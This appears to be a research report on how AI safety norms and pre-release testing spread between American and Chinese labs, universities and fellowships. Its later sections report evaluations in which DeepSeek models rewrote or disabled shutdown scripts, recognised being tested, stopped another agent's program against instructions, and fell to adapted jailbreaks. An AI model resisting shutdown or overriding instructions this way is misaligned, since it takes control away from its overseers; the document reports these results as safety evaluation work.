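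In October 2026, a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026). The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has joined discussions hosted by Concordia AI. Kwan Yee Ng, who leads Concordia AI's international work, said the American researchers mainly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks.

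This visit brought information about China to Americans, while most people expect safety norms to travel in the other direction. It may have made the American staff less likely to assume that nobody in China cares about AI safety. Concordia AI can pass on concerns and explain policies, but because it doesn't build frontier models, it is less well placed to teach a practical skill such as red-teaming. The well-informed non-builders in Collins's laser study were in a similar position.

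American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries agreed to another dialogue on AI in September 2026. Talks between governments could lead to binding rules for labs, which would affect researchers trained at home more through law than through personal contact.

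### Pugwash and the locks on nuclear weapons

Supporters of small meetings often point to the Cold War. The Pugwash conferences, which began in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957, brought American, Soviet and other scientists together as private individuals to discuss nuclear weapons. In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler argues that these and similar meetings helped spread American ideas about arms control to Soviet experts, who then took them to their leaders.

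The hardest of those ideas to accept was that defending your own cities could be dangerous. If one side could shoot down incoming missiles, the other might fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so build more missiles or even strike first in a crisis. Soviet leaders at first found this absurd, and the premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected it when American officials raised it in 1967. But in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. Pugwash was only part of the reason, since such defences were also extremely expensive and didn't work well. Still, most of the Soviet scientists involved had trained at home, so the case suggests that a few short meetings can be enough for such experts to adopt a foreign idea.

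In the early 1960s, the United States also gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both countries clearly gained if neither had an accidental detonation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

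The comparison with AI fails in several ways. A lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful, but some safety techniques make AI models more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it better behaved and a better product. An American lab that teaches a Chinese rival such a method may be helping it compete. Tests for biological or nuclear dangers can themselves contain sensitive information. The principle of a lock can also be explained briefly, but much of red-teaming probably can't.

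The Soviet scientists in Pugwash also had far fewer people to persuade, because a handful of leaders could sign a treaty and order the armed forces to obey it. AI safety norms depend on what thousands of engineers do in many competing companies, and most of those engineers will never attend an expert dialogue. Bucknall and colleagues think that shared safety protocols and methods for verifying what AI developers are doing may be suitable areas for rivals to cooperate. Such work would bring in people who run tests themselves, whereas Pugwash needed only people who could persuade a government.

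## Courses, supervisors and fellowships

Nearly all AI engineers have a degree, so universities can reach people whom a meeting like Pugwash can't. Course descriptions in both China and the United States mention ideas such as fairness and alignment more often than red-teaming or reporting flaws. The best-known programmes for learning safety research by doing it are fellowships in Berkeley and London, which some Chinese students would struggle to attend. That leaves doctoral supervisors to provide much of this training in China.

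### Ethics in American computing degrees

About once a decade, professional societies publish guidelines for what a computer science degree should contain. The ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the AAAI produced the latest version, CS2023. According to ACM/IEEE-CS/AAAI's *Executive Summary* (2024), it has 17 subject areas and keeps the list of topics that every graduate must know to a minimum. One area, "Society, Ethics, and the Profession", is significantly larger than in the 2013 version. *Strategies for Operationalizing the CS2023 Society-Ethics-Profession Recommendations* explains that each of the other 16 areas has its own ethics unit. A draft of the ethics area, ACM's *SEP* (2022), relies on the societies' codes of conduct and suggests raising ethical questions through ordinary exercises, such as a program that controls a laser during eye surgery.

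AI gets 12 of the 270 core hours, up from none in 2013. None of the 12 AI units has alignment or safety in its name, though one that every student should take covers AI's applications and its effects on society.

These are recommendations, and it is unclear how closely universities follow them. In *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) found no documentation of any university applying the guidelines to its whole curriculum. They searched the websites of 569 institutions, which together produce 86% of American computer science graduates, and found 73 AI majors. Of the 66 majors with complete published requirements, more than a third require a course on AI ethics. Just under a quarter of the 87 AI minors they analysed do so.

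The count leaves out ethics taught inside other courses, such as the short ethics modules that Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme adds to ordinary computing courses. *Combating The Machine Ethics Crisis* (2020) favours this approach partly because computing courses enrol far more students than small ethics seminars. The count also covers only AI degrees, which were rare until recently, so most researchers now working in American labs probably studied something else.

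The University of Amsterdam chose a separate course on fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency, which all its AI master's students must take. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes the instructors' worry that technical students would see it as a "distraction from the real material". They concentrated on algorithms and on whether published results can be reproduced. The course may prepare students for red-teaming better than its subject suggests, because checking somebody else's result is closer to a safety tester's daily work than discussing a case study is.

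*Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026) compares the AI teaching at five universities, none of which had a dedicated course on AI ethics. Their students also got little practical experience of modern AI, and faculty members blamed slow bureaucracy and rivalry between departments for outdated syllabuses. This suggests the universities were slow to update their teaching in general, so the lack of ethics courses isn't good evidence that Bangladeshi academics reject the norm.

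### What alignment courses cover

University courses on alignment are very new. *About This Course*, the introduction to a course given in winter 2024, says that this was, to the instructor's knowledge, only the fifth time a major university had taught the subject as a regular course. Three of the other four had started within the previous six months. Someone who finished a doctorate before then, in China or the United States, very probably learned about alignment outside the classroom. Any difference in safety norms between Chinese researchers trained in China and Americans of the same age would therefore be hard to attribute to their degrees.

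Several universities now use "alignment" in course titles, but not all in the same sense. *CS 690S* at the University of Massachusetts surveys the methods AI researchers have used to set a system's objectives and control its behaviour. Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* is about AI much smarter than people. Zhu Yixin of Peking University lists a course on large language models and alignment that he teaches with his colleague Yang Yaodong. Tsinghua students can also take it. Hong Kong Baptist University has a course called *AIDM7880 AI Alignment and Data Governance*.

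| University | What the course description emphasises |
| --- | --- |
| Massachusetts | Learning from demonstrations and human feedback; inferring goals from behaviour; robustness; supervising systems whose work is hard to check; working out what happens inside a model |
| Stanford | Making a superintelligence act as its human operator intends, and why it might not |
| Peking and Tsinghua | Theory, algorithms and hardware for language models; accelerated computing |
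| Hong Kong Baptist | Fair use of data; biased algorithms; how governments and firms govern data; practice with auditing tools |

The Peking course seems to be mostly about building language models, with alignment as part of that work. Its students probably learn how to train a model to behave well, but the description doesn't show whether they also learn to look for ways the training has failed. In the Hong Kong course, alignment is mainly about bias and data, as it is in many American courses on AI ethics. The differences could be due to localisation, but they could equally be due to the departments teaching the courses, since a data governance specialist in Massachusetts might well design something close to the Hong Kong course.

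The Massachusetts, Peking and Hong Kong descriptions don't mention red-teaming or coordinated disclosure. A lecturer may still cover red-teaming under robustness or auditing. Disclosure is easier to leave out because it isn't a research topic in the way robustness is.

Students in China can also take an American university's alignment course without leaving the country. *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, 2025) introduces one at New York University's Shanghai campus. The first lecture set aside 20 minutes to define alignment and 15 to explain why it matters and what could happen without it. Courses in the United States are harder for outsiders to join. Stanford lets only its own students sit in on CS120, its introductory AI safety course, and Harvard (2025) expects students on its 13-lecture course to be able to write proofs and train a basic neural network. The Massachusetts course has no formal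 prerequisites and links to all its required reading, so a student in Hangzhou could follow most of it alone, but would have no one to correct mistakes.

Nobody seems to have compared safety teaching across countries systematically. A 2024 study by He and colleagues, summarised by Muzny and colleagues, found that 21% to 41% of the required courses in AI degrees at eight leading Chinese and American universities were about AI. Those figures don't show how much of the teaching concerned safety. Automating the comparison would be risky for now. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) used a language model to find trends in a set of syllabuses, and the model counted more syllabuses than the set contained.

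### Fellowships in Berkeley and London

Much safety training takes place outside degree courses, in programmes run by nonprofits. The largest is probably BlueDot Impact, which began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. Participants take its free online courses in groups. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, its first safety course, in 2022, had 400 participants. It trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and by 2026 the total was over 10,000. It doesn't break these figures down by country, so they don't show how many participants live in China or India.

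BlueDot Impact teaches mainly concepts, at least at the start. The second unit of one of its courses, *What is AI alignment?*, consists of a little over two hours of reading and other material, with titles such as "What risks does AI pose?" and "How we could stumble into AI catastrophe". Someone who finishes it should know what worries people at Anthropic. Many Chinese readers of *AI 2027* knew that too, but BlueDot's participants also get to discuss it with one another.

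MATS, a research fellowship based mainly in Berkeley, teaches through apprenticeship. For about three months, each fellow works on a project with a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Ryan Kidd, one of its leaders, argues that safety researchers take a long time to train and often need an apprenticeship, which includes "illegible knowledge transfer" from a small pool of mentors. Collins reached a similar conclusion about laser builders. Kidd has an interest in making this argument because MATS provides apprenticeships, but he has also watched many people try to become safety researchers.

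Apprenticeship is slow to expand. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported that MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors in the winter of 2023–24. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Summer 2026 Program* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The number of fellows less than doubled, while BlueDot's total grew many times over. If good practice depends on working beside someone who already does it, only a few hundred people a year can learn it, and most Americans and most Chinese will miss out.

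Money is less of an obstacle than location. MATS offers each fellow in the programme starting in January 2027 $19,200 to live on, $24,000 of computing, and free housing, food and travel. It also pays for a J-1 visa, an American exchange visa. Proclamation 10043, the American visa restriction described earlier, could still keep out a graduate of Beihang University who won a place. MATS also had a site in London in autumn 2026, where the American rule doesn't apply, but its call for applicants mentioned immigration support only for Berkeley. Like BlueDot, MATS gives no figures by country in its headline results.

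### Few independent programmes in China

China's rules make it difficult to set up a program like MATS there. According to EconoTimes, foreign nonprofits must either register an office in China or run temporary activities through a Chinese partner and use that partner's bank account. Domestic funding is also scarce. In an October 2026 essay cited by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino argues that independent safety researchers in China have few full-time jobs open to them and "basically no money". The available figures on Chinese donations don't separate out AI safety, so the amount is hard to check.

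Conditions for AI safety research in China used to be worse. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, an older forum post, described Chinese safety forums as full of expatriates and people outside China who mostly repeated or translated Western ideas. The author knew of only one Chinese group doing technical alignment work, and its founder was paying for everything personally. This was one person's impression and probably too harsh even then. Concordia AI's 2026 report identified 28 key safety research groups. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, also reports in *China-related AI safety and governance* that more organisations are working on safety in and with China than when it published its first guide in 2018.

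Most of those groups are at universities, so someone who wants to learn safety research in China will probably learn it as a student, under a professor who also decides what they work on and whether they graduate. A doctoral student depends on the same supervisor for years, while an American fellow can leave MATS after three months and ignore the mentor's advice.

### A returnee and his student

A few professors may be enough to train many of China's safety researchers. Concordia AI's 2024 report listed 11 key groups, and a group needed only one senior author with three or more frontier safety papers in roughly a year to qualify. The report counted two centres at Tsinghua as one group because Huang Minlie had led the relevant work at both. If most of these professors trained abroad, those returnees could be passing on foreign norms to a much larger generation trained in China.

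Yang Yaodong, whose group at Peking University works on alignment, is executive director of the university's Center for AI Safety and Governance. His university profile lists an award under a scheme for Chinese students returning from overseas. According to the university, the group's work includes a method for training models with human feedback that takes safety into account, and BeaverTails, a dataset that American teams later used. The group sums up alignment as robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. It also uses the standard that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless, which Anthropic did much to popularise.

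One of Yang's doctoral students, Jiaming Ji, studies at Peking University and is a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Ji works on safety alignment and has contributed to Baichuan2, an open-weight Chinese language model. Safety ideas may therefore have passed from a returnee to a student trained in China, and then into a model that people use.

One professor and one student are far too few to show whether the pattern is common. Even this case doesn't settle how Yang learned about safety. As with He Jiankui, it matters what a returnee did abroad as well as where, and Yang's profile shows that he returned from abroad but not that he worked there with people who tested models for danger. He specialises in game theory and systems of several interacting AI agents, and he could have come to alignment through papers after he got home.

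A better test would record where the senior authors from all 28 groups did their doctorates and whether those doctorates involved any safety work, then follow their students into their first jobs. If returnees pass on the norms, their students should test models more thoroughly than students whose supervisors never left China. The choice of groups would still need care, because prominent professors attract strong students, who might do careful work under anyone. In 2024, eight of the 11 groups had a senior safety author who had won or been nominated for a leading conference's paper award, or who was among the most-cited 2% of scientists in the field.

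Chinese students may also learn from the ethics committees that universities must set up under the 2026 rules Concordia AI described. A student who has to explain a project's dangers to a committee may remember the experience better than a lecture. If the committee approves every project, though, the student may learn how to fill in the form but little about safety.

### Whether ethics teaching changes conduct

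It is much easier to find out what universities teach than what their graduates go on to do. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023) is a classroom study of whether a public collection of AI failures makes students more aware of AI's harms. It reports that there was still little empirical work on the effects of case studies in American engineering ethics. Students who become more aware of these harms may still not act differently later.

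The Oslo study of medical doctoral students is discouraging, but it was about research integrity in general. A course might do little to make someone more honest and still persuade them that developers should test a model before release.

MATS has the most encouraging figure, with three-quarters of the people who completed the programme before 2026 now working in AI alignment, transparency or security. But many of them would probably have done so anyway. Kidd put the acceptance rate at about 15% and noted that many rejected applicants were already very proficient researchers or engineers. The figure also covers only careers, not whether former fellows find more faults than their colleagues or are more willing to delay a launch.

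Nobody appears to have followed students from a safety course into AI companies and measured any of this, but researchers have workable ways to start. MATS could compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should be about equally able. Amsterdam added its compulsory course to an existing degree, so researchers could compare students from just before and just after the change.

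An even smaller experiment could test disclosure. An instructor could spend ten minutes teaching one of two classes how to report problems, then have both classes examine a chatbot with a flaw the instructor had planted. The instructor would count how many students in each class reported the flaw to the chatbot's maker before telling anyone else. Running the same exercise in Hangzhou and Boston would give a first measure of whether the rule of telling the maker first is as easy to teach in one country as in the other.

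## Lab safety frameworks and testing before release

A graduate who knows how to test a model can use that skill before a launch only if the employer makes time for it. Lab safety frameworks are meant to secure that time, because a company that publishes one promises to run certain tests and to hold a model back if the results are bad enough. American companies wrote the first frameworks in 2023, and companies in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates soon followed. Chinese labs have published much less, but in the second half of 2026 some of them paid for outside tests or delayed the release of a model's weights, so they may be doing more than they have publicly promised.

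### How a framework works

For each severe risk it covers, a framework usually sets a capability threshold, describes the tests that would show whether a model has reached it, and lists the safeguards the lab would then need before releasing the model.

Suppose Halden AI, the imaginary lab with two testers, writes a more serious framework than its first. One risk it covers is cyberattacks, and the threshold is a model that can break into a well-defended company network without expert help. Halden can't test this on real companies, so it builds 20 practice networks and counts five break-ins as a warning. It sets the warning low because testers rarely get the best performance out of a new model in a few weeks.

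The next model breaks into seven networks. Halden must either run harder tests that show the model is still below the threshold or add safeguards, such as watching customers' accounts for signs of hacking and protecting the weights from theft. If it can do neither by launch day, it must delay the launch.

Halden could still cheat at almost every step. It could build practice networks that are unusually hard to enter, or treat seven as close enough to five on launch day. Someone who reads only the published framework wouldn't know whether it had done either.

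### Six frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The South Korean internet company Naver published a framework in June 2024, and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, did so in February 2025. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI wrote a framework as a template for any developer. Labs revise these documents often, so the table lists the version of each one it describes.

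| Framework | Main severe risks | What happens at a threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023–2025 versions | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI that does AI research by itself | Stronger safeguards against misuse and theft |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development too at "Critical" |
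| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The same weapons as Anthropic; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that resist control | A review of the safeguards before release |
| Naver, June 2024 | Loss of control; misuse | Release to authorised users only, or no release until safeguards are ready |
| G42, February 2025 | Biological threats; cyberattacks | Higher levels of safeguards and security |
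| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, July 2025 | Misuse; loss of control; accidents; harm to society at large | Controlled release past a "yellow line"; suspension past a "red line" |

Naver appears to have borrowed a testing schedule as well as the general idea. Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months and after each fourfold increase in effective training compute. Naver planned to assess its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had risen sixfold. Naver's document is much shorter, however, and says less about which abilities would count as dangerous. G42 kept the American idea of capability thresholds but initially covered only two risks.

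The Shanghai template covers more kinds of risk than the American frameworks do, and it states more directly that a developer must suspend development, deployment or both when a model crosses the red line. But the template is not binding, and a company can more easily promise to stop when it is writing advice for others.

Shanghai AI Lab applied the template to existing models. Import AI's *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us* describes the resulting study, a roughly 100-page assessment of around 20 Chinese and Western models. The tests covered self-replication, strategic deception and automated AI research, among other risks, and American safety researchers commonly study all three. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Import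 AI concludes that Chinese and Western researchers worry about similar things and get similar results. That seems right for Shanghai AI Lab, but it is a state-backed research institute, and companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have different reasons to test.

The Chinese government's list of AI risks also overlaps with the American ones. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* compares the framework from TC260, the Chinese standards committee, with Anthropic's policy and finds that both cover the risk of AI helping with weapons of mass destruction. TC260 also warns about AI systems that copy themselves beyond human control, and Anthropic's policy covers automated AI research partly because it could make such copying possible.

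### When a promise changed a launch

Published frameworks have sometimes led labs to take burdensome precautions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and extra filters against biological and chemical misuse. Anthropic hadn't established that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but its policy required the safeguards because it could no longer rule that out. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological risks two months later, when it launched an agent that could operate a computer for its users.

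In both cases the company added safeguards and launched anyway. Cases where a framework alone kept a finished model off the market are much harder to find, and the labs that first promised to hold models back have weakened that promise. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI says it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. A researcher in Hangzhou who read only Anthropic's 2023 policy would therefore have learned a stricter norm than the company now follows.

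The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a set of grades from an American campaign group, found a similar slackening in testing. Anthropic ranked in the top three, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but had left human uplift trials out of its latest round of risk assessment. These trials measure whether people with a model do better at a dangerous task than people without it.

The index placed xAI, Zhipu, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud in a second tier, well behind those three. It found major gaps in their frameworks, risk assessment disclosures and whistleblower protections. Two of the five, xAI and Meta, are American and had many employees who had trained or worked near the people who invented these norms. So the widest gap in December 2025 was between the top three companies and the rest, which only loosely matches a difference between countries.

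### After the Seoul summit

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They would use it to define the level at which severe risks became intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

Naver and G42 met the Seoul deadline, but Zhipu and the French company Mistral didn't. Mistral later signed the EU's code of practice, which requires a safety framework but lets signatories send it to the regulator without publishing all of it. Missing the deadline is therefore poor evidence about what Mistral does now.

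These four companies fit poorly with the idea that norms travel with people. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had worked at DeepMind, and his co-founders came from Meta. If contact with the original circle were enough, Mistral should have been among the first to deliver. But Mensch's research at DeepMind was mainly on making language models larger and more efficient, so he may have had as little to do with safety testing as He Jiankui had with clinical trials. Naver may have moved early because its government co-hosted the summit, which would suggest that attention at home mattered more than anyone's career.

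Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a set of domestic safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models' limits, and study frontier risks. Most of this resembles what American companies had already promised. The Chinese commitments give more prominence to data and infrastructure security, as we might expect, since Chinese uses one word for both safety and security.

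The Chinese pledge omits the Seoul commitments' promise to define an intolerable level of risk and withhold any model that exceeds it. A signatory could therefore keep the whole pledge and still release a model with alarming test results. Zhipu signed both, but had not carried out the Seoul promise by the deadline.

### Thirty-one results for 857 releases

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, has done the largest count of what Chinese developers publish. It examined 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main results.

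| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| … available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases presumably had some safety information but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model. Nine of the 31 matched results came out early, and the other 22 came out only after people could use the model.

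Counting all 857 models makes the companies look worse than counting only their main models would. If a company released a model in six sizes, each with a basic and a chat version, and published thorough tests of only the largest chat version, it would score one out of 12, even though it had tested the version most likely to be dangerous. Alibaba in particular releases large families of open models. The period also begins almost two years before ChatGPT's release, when hardly any developer anywhere published a safety report with a new model.

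However, the figures are low even under assumptions that favor the companies. If each of the nine companies had launched only two major models a year since the start of 2023, there would have been about 67. Nine results by launch would be 13% of that total, assuming all nine were for major models.

The more serious problem is that the norm is about testing, but the count covers only what companies published. China Economic Review notes that the companies could have tested privately. Most of them certainly did some testing, because Chinese law requires it, though the required test provides little information about weapons or loss of control. The count of 813 releases therefore shows that public declarations were very weak, but not how many models were released untested.

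Nobody appears to have made the same count for American and European labs. It would probably be higher for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which normally publish a system card with a major model. But a count of every release would also include small and specialised models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral that get little or no separate safety documentation. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that almost all leading developers report results on ability tests, while reporting on safety and related benchmarks remains patchy. Some of what SemiAnalysis found is therefore common among leading developers in general.

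### Excuses and silence

American labs have publicly fallen short of the norm. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its model card, a short safety document, only weeks later. It said the first release was experimental. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April without a system card and said the model wasn't at the frontier. Neither excuse was especially good, but a company makes such an excuse only if it accepts that people expected a report. Finnemore and Sikkink would count both excuses as evidence of a norm.

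DeepSeek at first gave outsiders nothing comparable, and when it released its V3.2 model, they were unsure whether it had done any safety testing. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* says V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but argues that a developer has to find out whether a model is dangerous before releasing the weights, because nobody can take them back. Its example is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that people discovered after its release could produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate.

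General secrecy doesn't explain this silence well, because DeepSeek publishes its training methods in unusual detail. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company's admission that its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's fullest safety assessment before 2026, the supplement on R1, came out with the R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025, about eight months after the model. That timing suggests DeepSeek was willing to report safety results in a scientific paper but didn't yet regard reporting them as a normal part of a launch.

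### The test that DeepSeek paid for

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published an assessment that DeepSeek had commissioned of the August version of its flagship V4 Pro model. DeepSeek's earlier record gave little reason to expect this. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compares the model with the April version and with leading models from Zhipu, Moonshot and OpenAI.

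Testers ran standard benchmarks, then tried to break the model's safeguards with jailbreaks that they adapted as they went. They ran the tests with and without guardrails, which are extra filters around the model. They also checked whether the model had seen the test questions in training, realised it was being tested, or reached answers by an unintended route. Each of these problems can make a score meaningless, and a laboratory that simply copied a public benchmark could easily miss all of them.

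The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed and open models in all five areas. It could help people find and exploit software flaws, but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It scored above human baselines on some biology benchmarks. The August version was much safer than its predecessor, and with guardrails it did at least as well as comparable open-weight models.

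The safeguards were weak against determined attackers. Adapted jailbreaks cut V4 Pro's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain for biological risks, but the model has open weights, so anyone who downloads it can leave the guardrails off. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that FAR.AI, an American research group, had already called the model's built-in safeguards brittle.

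In 40% of the relevant cases in shutdown tests without guardrails, the model rewrote the script meant to switch it off. With guardrails, it did so in 12%. These figures are hard to interpret because the model often recognised that it was being tested, which might have led it to behave better than usual or to play along with a scenario that seemed to invite resistance. Concordia AI itself urges caution about the results.

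Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and gave up any right to review, revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI also offers consulting to developers, so it has some incentive to please them, but the published findings are not especially flattering.

The assessment's main weakness is that it came late. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released this version on 13 August and that the assessment appeared on 25 November. By then, users had had the weights for about 15 weeks, and DeepSeek had released a newer model, V4.1 Flash. In SemiAnalysis's terms, this would be a matched result that arrived after launch. It can influence how DeepSeek builds its next model, but it couldn't have prevented this one's release.

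### Criticism from Beijing

Another Chinese group tested V4.1 Flash without being invited to. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 evaluations by Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University. Fangcun took no money or free computing from DeepSeek and used the same public connection as any customer.

Fangcun found that V4.1 Flash was safer than earlier V4 models in several respects. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In one long task, it stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that program alone. Fangcun thought the model could still put finishing a task ahead of caution.

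The 39% is almost the same as Concordia AI's 40%, but the two groups tested different models under different conditions, so the match may be a coincidence. The drop to 2% suggests that much of the behaviour came from a model continuing its task when nobody had said whether shutdown was acceptable. That is still a fault, because users won't always remember to give the instruction.

Fangcun's report is also a sign of disapproval from within DeepSeek's own professional community. A group from China's leading technical university publicly criticised DeepSeek, the country's best-known AI company, over shutdown and human oversight. AsiaOne calls such a public assessment unusual. DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, so we can't tell whether it felt any need to justify itself.

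Fangcun finished testing V4.1 Flash eight days after its release. In its first week, the model processed about 33.6 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, on one online platform. Outside testers who have to wait for the public launch will nearly always be too late to protect the first users.

Stan reports that Tencent worked with Fangcun and another safety firm, Alice, to test its Hy4 model before release. Tencent therefore followed the norm of testing before launch more closely than DeepSeek did, although DeepSeek gave its evaluator unusually clear guarantees of independence.

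### Zhipu holds back its weights

Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is the best recent example of a Chinese lab holding back a model's weights for safety testing. Zhipu made the model by further training its predecessor, GLM-5.2, to improve at coding and agentic work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the model also became better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Zhipu decided to test its safety before releasing the weights.

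The delay made sense for an open model. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had warned in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who run an open model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist jailbreaks well. Zhipu could do little about this once people had copies of the weights, whereas a closed lab can still tighten its filters after a launch.

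OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 for fear of misuse, so Zhipu may have taken the idea from abroad. It could also have come up with the idea independently, because any company that sees its model becoming good at hacking has an obvious reason to wait. It isn't clear whether Zhipu had set a threshold beforehand or decided when it saw the results. If it decided when it saw the results, it held back the model as a safety framework would require, but without having promised to, which is roughly the reverse of what Halden did.

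Other observers saw the same launch as evidence of haste. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) presents it as part of a trend in which Chinese labs tune open models for cyber tasks while some American labs slow their releases over security risks. GLM-5.3 trailed only two American models among those Zhipu tested on one benchmark for exploiting real software flaws. Both accounts can be true, because Zhipu chose to build a more capable model and then took more care than usual in releasing it.

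### ByteDance hires for alignment

In October 2026 Seed, ByteDance's AI research unit, created a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. OpenAI's framework also has "preparedness" in its title. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) lists the department's tasks, which include alignment training, safety assessment, risk monitoring and preventing the misuse of models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Chinese reports, the department is the first of its kind at a frontier lab in China.

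Seed publicly gave a commercial reason for setting up the team, saying that safety and alignment would determine whether companies can deploy models at scale, as AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports. It promised the team computing resources comparable to those of the groups that build frontier models, and said it would seek independent testing. If Seed provides the promised computing resources, that would be a stronger sign of adoption than the department's name, because computing power spent on safety isn't available for making models more capable.

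For now, the department is mostly a plan, and Seed was looking for only ten new researchers. DoNews' *字节跳动Seed成立国内首个AI安全与对齐部门* (2026), an automatically generated summary, says the department combines an existing responsible-AI team with part of the chat products team, so some of the change is a reorganisation. ByteDance had also reportedly created a separate top-level department for AI data and safety in August, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). Neither move shows whether the new staff will be able to delay a launch.

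ByteDance fits better than DeepSeek with the view that researchers carry norms across borders. The department's head reports to Wu Yonghui, who leads Seed and spent many years at Google. The new jobs are in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, so some staff will be able to move between ByteDance and American labs without relocating. But Wu's background is mainly in building AI systems, so saying he brought safety practices with him would be a guess.

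### Watching models without asking the labs

Outsiders can track a company's models without its cooperation. Concordia AI runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it describes as the first third-party platform of its kind in China. The platform uses benchmarks, red-teaming and data analysis to compare leading models' risks of misuse and loss of control. Concordia AI launched a second version in July 2026, and in August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise could come from the new version's methods, since the report came only weeks after the launch.

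Like a lab's safety framework, the monitor has thresholds, but they don't oblige a developer to do anything. Its influence depends on whether customers, officials or rival labs care about a bad score. They are more likely to care if the company is named, but the state think tank CAICT usually hasn't named companies.

CAICT's tests show where Chinese developers have put their effort. In the second quarter of 2026, CAICT tested AI agents and found that forbidden content was mostly under control, apart from some invented facts, but that the agents behaved harmfully at high rates in other areas, according to ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*. Companies have to control content to get a product approved, so it isn't surprising that they are better at it than at things nobody has yet made them check.

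### How much evaluators can see

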